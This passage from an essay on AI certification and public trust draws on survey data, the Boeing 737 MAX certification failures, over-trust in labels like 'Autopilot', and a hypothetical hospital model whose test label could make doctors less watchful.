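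The survey evidence is consistent with this. In KPMG's statistical model, confidence in institutions and existing safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. The model predicted that a person one standard deviation higher on this measure would be 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. But all the answers came from one questionnaire, and someone who is generally optimistic about AI may answer every question favourably, so the model can't show that stronger regulation would raise trust.

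In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. AAA's measure of trust was 9% both before and after. The sanction may have reassured people while the accident worried them, so the unchanged figure is only weak evidence against Knowles and Richards, but it doesn't clearly support them either.

An authority needs evidence before it can punish anyone. Knowles and Richards accept this and consider documentation important, but for expert auditors rather than the public. A hospital regulator that wanted to withdraw a model for failing the oldest patients would first have to discover the failure, and it could use a synthetic test to decide where to look. Patients would then need to trust the regulator, but wouldn't need to understand the test. The American bank stress tests of 2009 worked partly in this way,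 since the government that published the results had also promised capital to banks that fell short.

This makes the 2023 proposal more plausible, but it also means public trust depends on whether the institution uses its evidence well. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when it doesn't. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly.

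Before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an unwanted nose-down movement. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulation reproduced the movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In a real aircraft, that fault also triggers several alarms at once. The test pilots therefore had an easier task than the crews of the two aircraft, and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly crews would respond proved wrong.

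After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed within months. Better tests might have prevented the first crash, but before the second, the FAA already had evidence of a serious risk and didn't act on it strongly enough.

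The damage to trust was clearest among other regulators, who had usually relied on the FAA's judgement. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator then reviewed the design independently. After the FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft, more than half of American adults in a December 2020 Reuters/Ipsos poll said they would probably avoid it.

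Large numbers of passengers have flown on the 737 MAX since then, but this may not mean that they trust it again, because many travellers don't check the type of aircraft before buying a ticket. The regulators' behaviour is more informative, because they had the expertise to judge the certification and spent time and money repeating part of it. Under the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicles, one authority's mistake about an automated car could similarly lead other authorities to doubt its approvals.

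### When people trust a model too much

Tests can produce too much trust, because people may treat a good result as approval for every use even if the test covered only some conditions. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults and reported in 2011 that 39% wrongly believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter wrongly believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Patients could easily make the same mistakes about an approved AI model.

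A driver-assistance system's name alone can lead people to overestimate what it can safely do. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told drivers the names of several systems without saying who made them or what they did. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. All of the systems required the driver to supervise the car.

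Experts can also rely too much on a system. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right in 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right in 82% and 46% of cases, respectively. The experiment didn't vary whether the system was certified, but it shows how much harm a certificate could do if it made doctors less watchful.

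Made-up numbers for the hospital model illustrate the risk. Suppose its label is based on tests of patients under 85, for whom the model is right 95% of the time. Doctors also use the model for older patients, for whom it is right only 60% of the time. Cautious doctors catch half of its errors, but doctors who feel reassured by the label catch only a tenth. The label then raises the expected number of uncaught errors from 2.5 to 4.5 per 100 younger patients, and from 20 to 36 per 100 older patients.

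Reassured doctors would also overrule fewer correct predictions, so the label might still do more good than harm for younger patients. That is much less likely for older patients, because the model makes fewer correct predictions for them and many more errors that doctors need to catch.

The label could state the conditions the tests covered, but people may not read it. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees admitted to often skipping such messages. The hospital could instead set the software to show a warning beside each prediction for a patient over 85, or to withhold the prediction until someone has tested the model on enough real patients of that age. Withholding predictions would prevent misplaced trust more reliably, but doctors would also lose the correct ones.
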